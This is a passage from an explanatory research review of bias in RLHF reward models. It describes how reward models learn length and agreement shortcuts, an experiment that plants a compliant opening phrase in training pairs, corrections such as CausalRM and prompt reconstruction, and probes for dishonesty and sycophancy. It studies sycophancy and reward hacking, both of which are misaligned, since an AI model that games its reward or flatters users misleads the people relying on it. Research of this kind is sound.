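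The researchers repeated this for sycophancy and tested five datasets for each behaviour. The restricted probes usually did better than ordinary ones on datasets they hadn't been trained on, but sometimes did worse on their training dataset. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and ordinary probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters, so "sycophancy" may cover more than one feature. Some test sets had as few as 22 examples, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. The characters are also staged, so the method may still select for what is typical of acting dishonestly on request.

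### Length and agreement in reward models

A reward model gives each answer a score r. The probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is then

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choices people made. The model can lower this loss by rewarding any property that is more common in preferred answers, such as greater length or agreement with the user.

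Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example with two answers to why leaves change colour. One is short and correct. The other is longer, partly in bold, and invents an "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the correct answer at −3.0468 and the wrong one at −3.0312. This tiny difference corresponds to a 50.4% probability of preferring the wrong answer, but a developer who keeps only the best-scoring answer would still keep the wrong one.

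On a standard benchmark, FsfairX chose the better answer 95.1% of the time when it was the longer one and 77.9% when it was the shorter one, but these two groups of pairs may also differ in difficulty. Rewriting tests avoid this problem by changing the length of a single answer. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) lengthened good answers without changing their content, shortened the results again, and compared how a reward model scored the longer and shorter versions. A standard model scored 24.6% on this test, where 50% means indifference to length. When one of two long answers drifted slightly off topic, the standard model scored 50.0%, so it showed no preference for the on-topic answer.

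Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that several reward models for mathematics gave long solutions markedly lower scores. A correction that always penalises length would make these models worse.

To study agreement as a shortcut, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training pairs. If the additions were independent, then whenever only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test pairs, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. A standard reward model trained on the altered pairs was 11.4 points less accurate on this test than one trained on the original pairs, and 5.8 points less accurate on datasets from other sources. This shows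 how easily a reward model learns to favor a compliant opening, but the phrase is a crude stand-in for sycophancy, because an answer can begin with it and still correct the user's mistake.

### What the corrections achieve

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for each character from the score. Another estimates the usual effect of length on scores and subtracts that. Shinoda and colleagues compared these with their own method, which finds the units in the network whose activations correlate most with length, bold text and three other features of style, and holds them at their median values. The test pairs are easy when the better answer also has the more elaborate style, and hard when the worse one does:

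| Correction to FsfairX | Easy | Normal | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimated length effect removed | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Style units held fixed | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Removing the estimated length effect reversed the bias, making accuracy higher on the hard pairs than on the easy ones. Shinoda and colleagues say their method avoids this trade-off, but for FsfairX it did so by changing almost nothing. On a smaller reward model, their method raised accuracy by 1.9 points on the hard pairs and lowered it by 0.5 points on the easy ones.

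Lu and colleagues change the training instead. Their method tries to reconstruct the prompt from the answer, on the idea that an answer to the point contains more information about the question. If u is a numerical summary of the answer and x one of the prompt, the reconstruction error is

‖Lu + b − x‖²

The matrix L and vector b are trained on four different answers to each prompt, so that quirks of individual answers tend to cancel out. The error then becomes an extra term in the reward model's loss. This raised the score on the length test from 24.6% to 48.0%, which made the model almost indifferent to length, and raised the score on the off-topic test from 50.0% to 64.2%. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, with most of the gain in reasoning. On safety questions, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, and by 4.2 points for a smaller model. Lu and colleagues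 explain that the right answer to a harmful request is often a refusal, which their measure can treat as off-topic.

CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, splits the network's representation into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. An additional classifier tries to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training removes whatever lets it succeed. With the planted phrase, CausalRM lost 1.7 points instead of 11.4. They also used several reward models to train a language model in mathematics:

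| Reward model | Right choices between answers, usual sources | Right choices, new sources | Problems solved after training, usual sources | Problems solved, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | – | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM is an earlier method also meant to filter out irrelevant information. It was almost as accurate as the standard reward model at choosing between existing answers, even from new sources. Yet the language model trained on its scores solved far fewer problems than it had before training, and the scores barely reflected the decline. A test on a fixed set of answers can miss a serious failure like this because it does not include the answers that the language model will learn to write. CausalRM did best on all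 four averages, but InfoRM's results show why the last two columns matter more than the first two.

All these methods need some basis for deciding which features are spurious. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that training can separate out the factors unrelated to a spurious feature if developers can measure that feature or a proxy for it, and it varies enough in the data. Without such a measurement, their method relies on differences between the people who compare the answers. If everyone cares about correctness but only some people prefer long answers, the preference they all share can be used to identify correctness, under further mathematical assumptions. If everyone prefers long answers, the comparisons contain no evidence that length is spurious.
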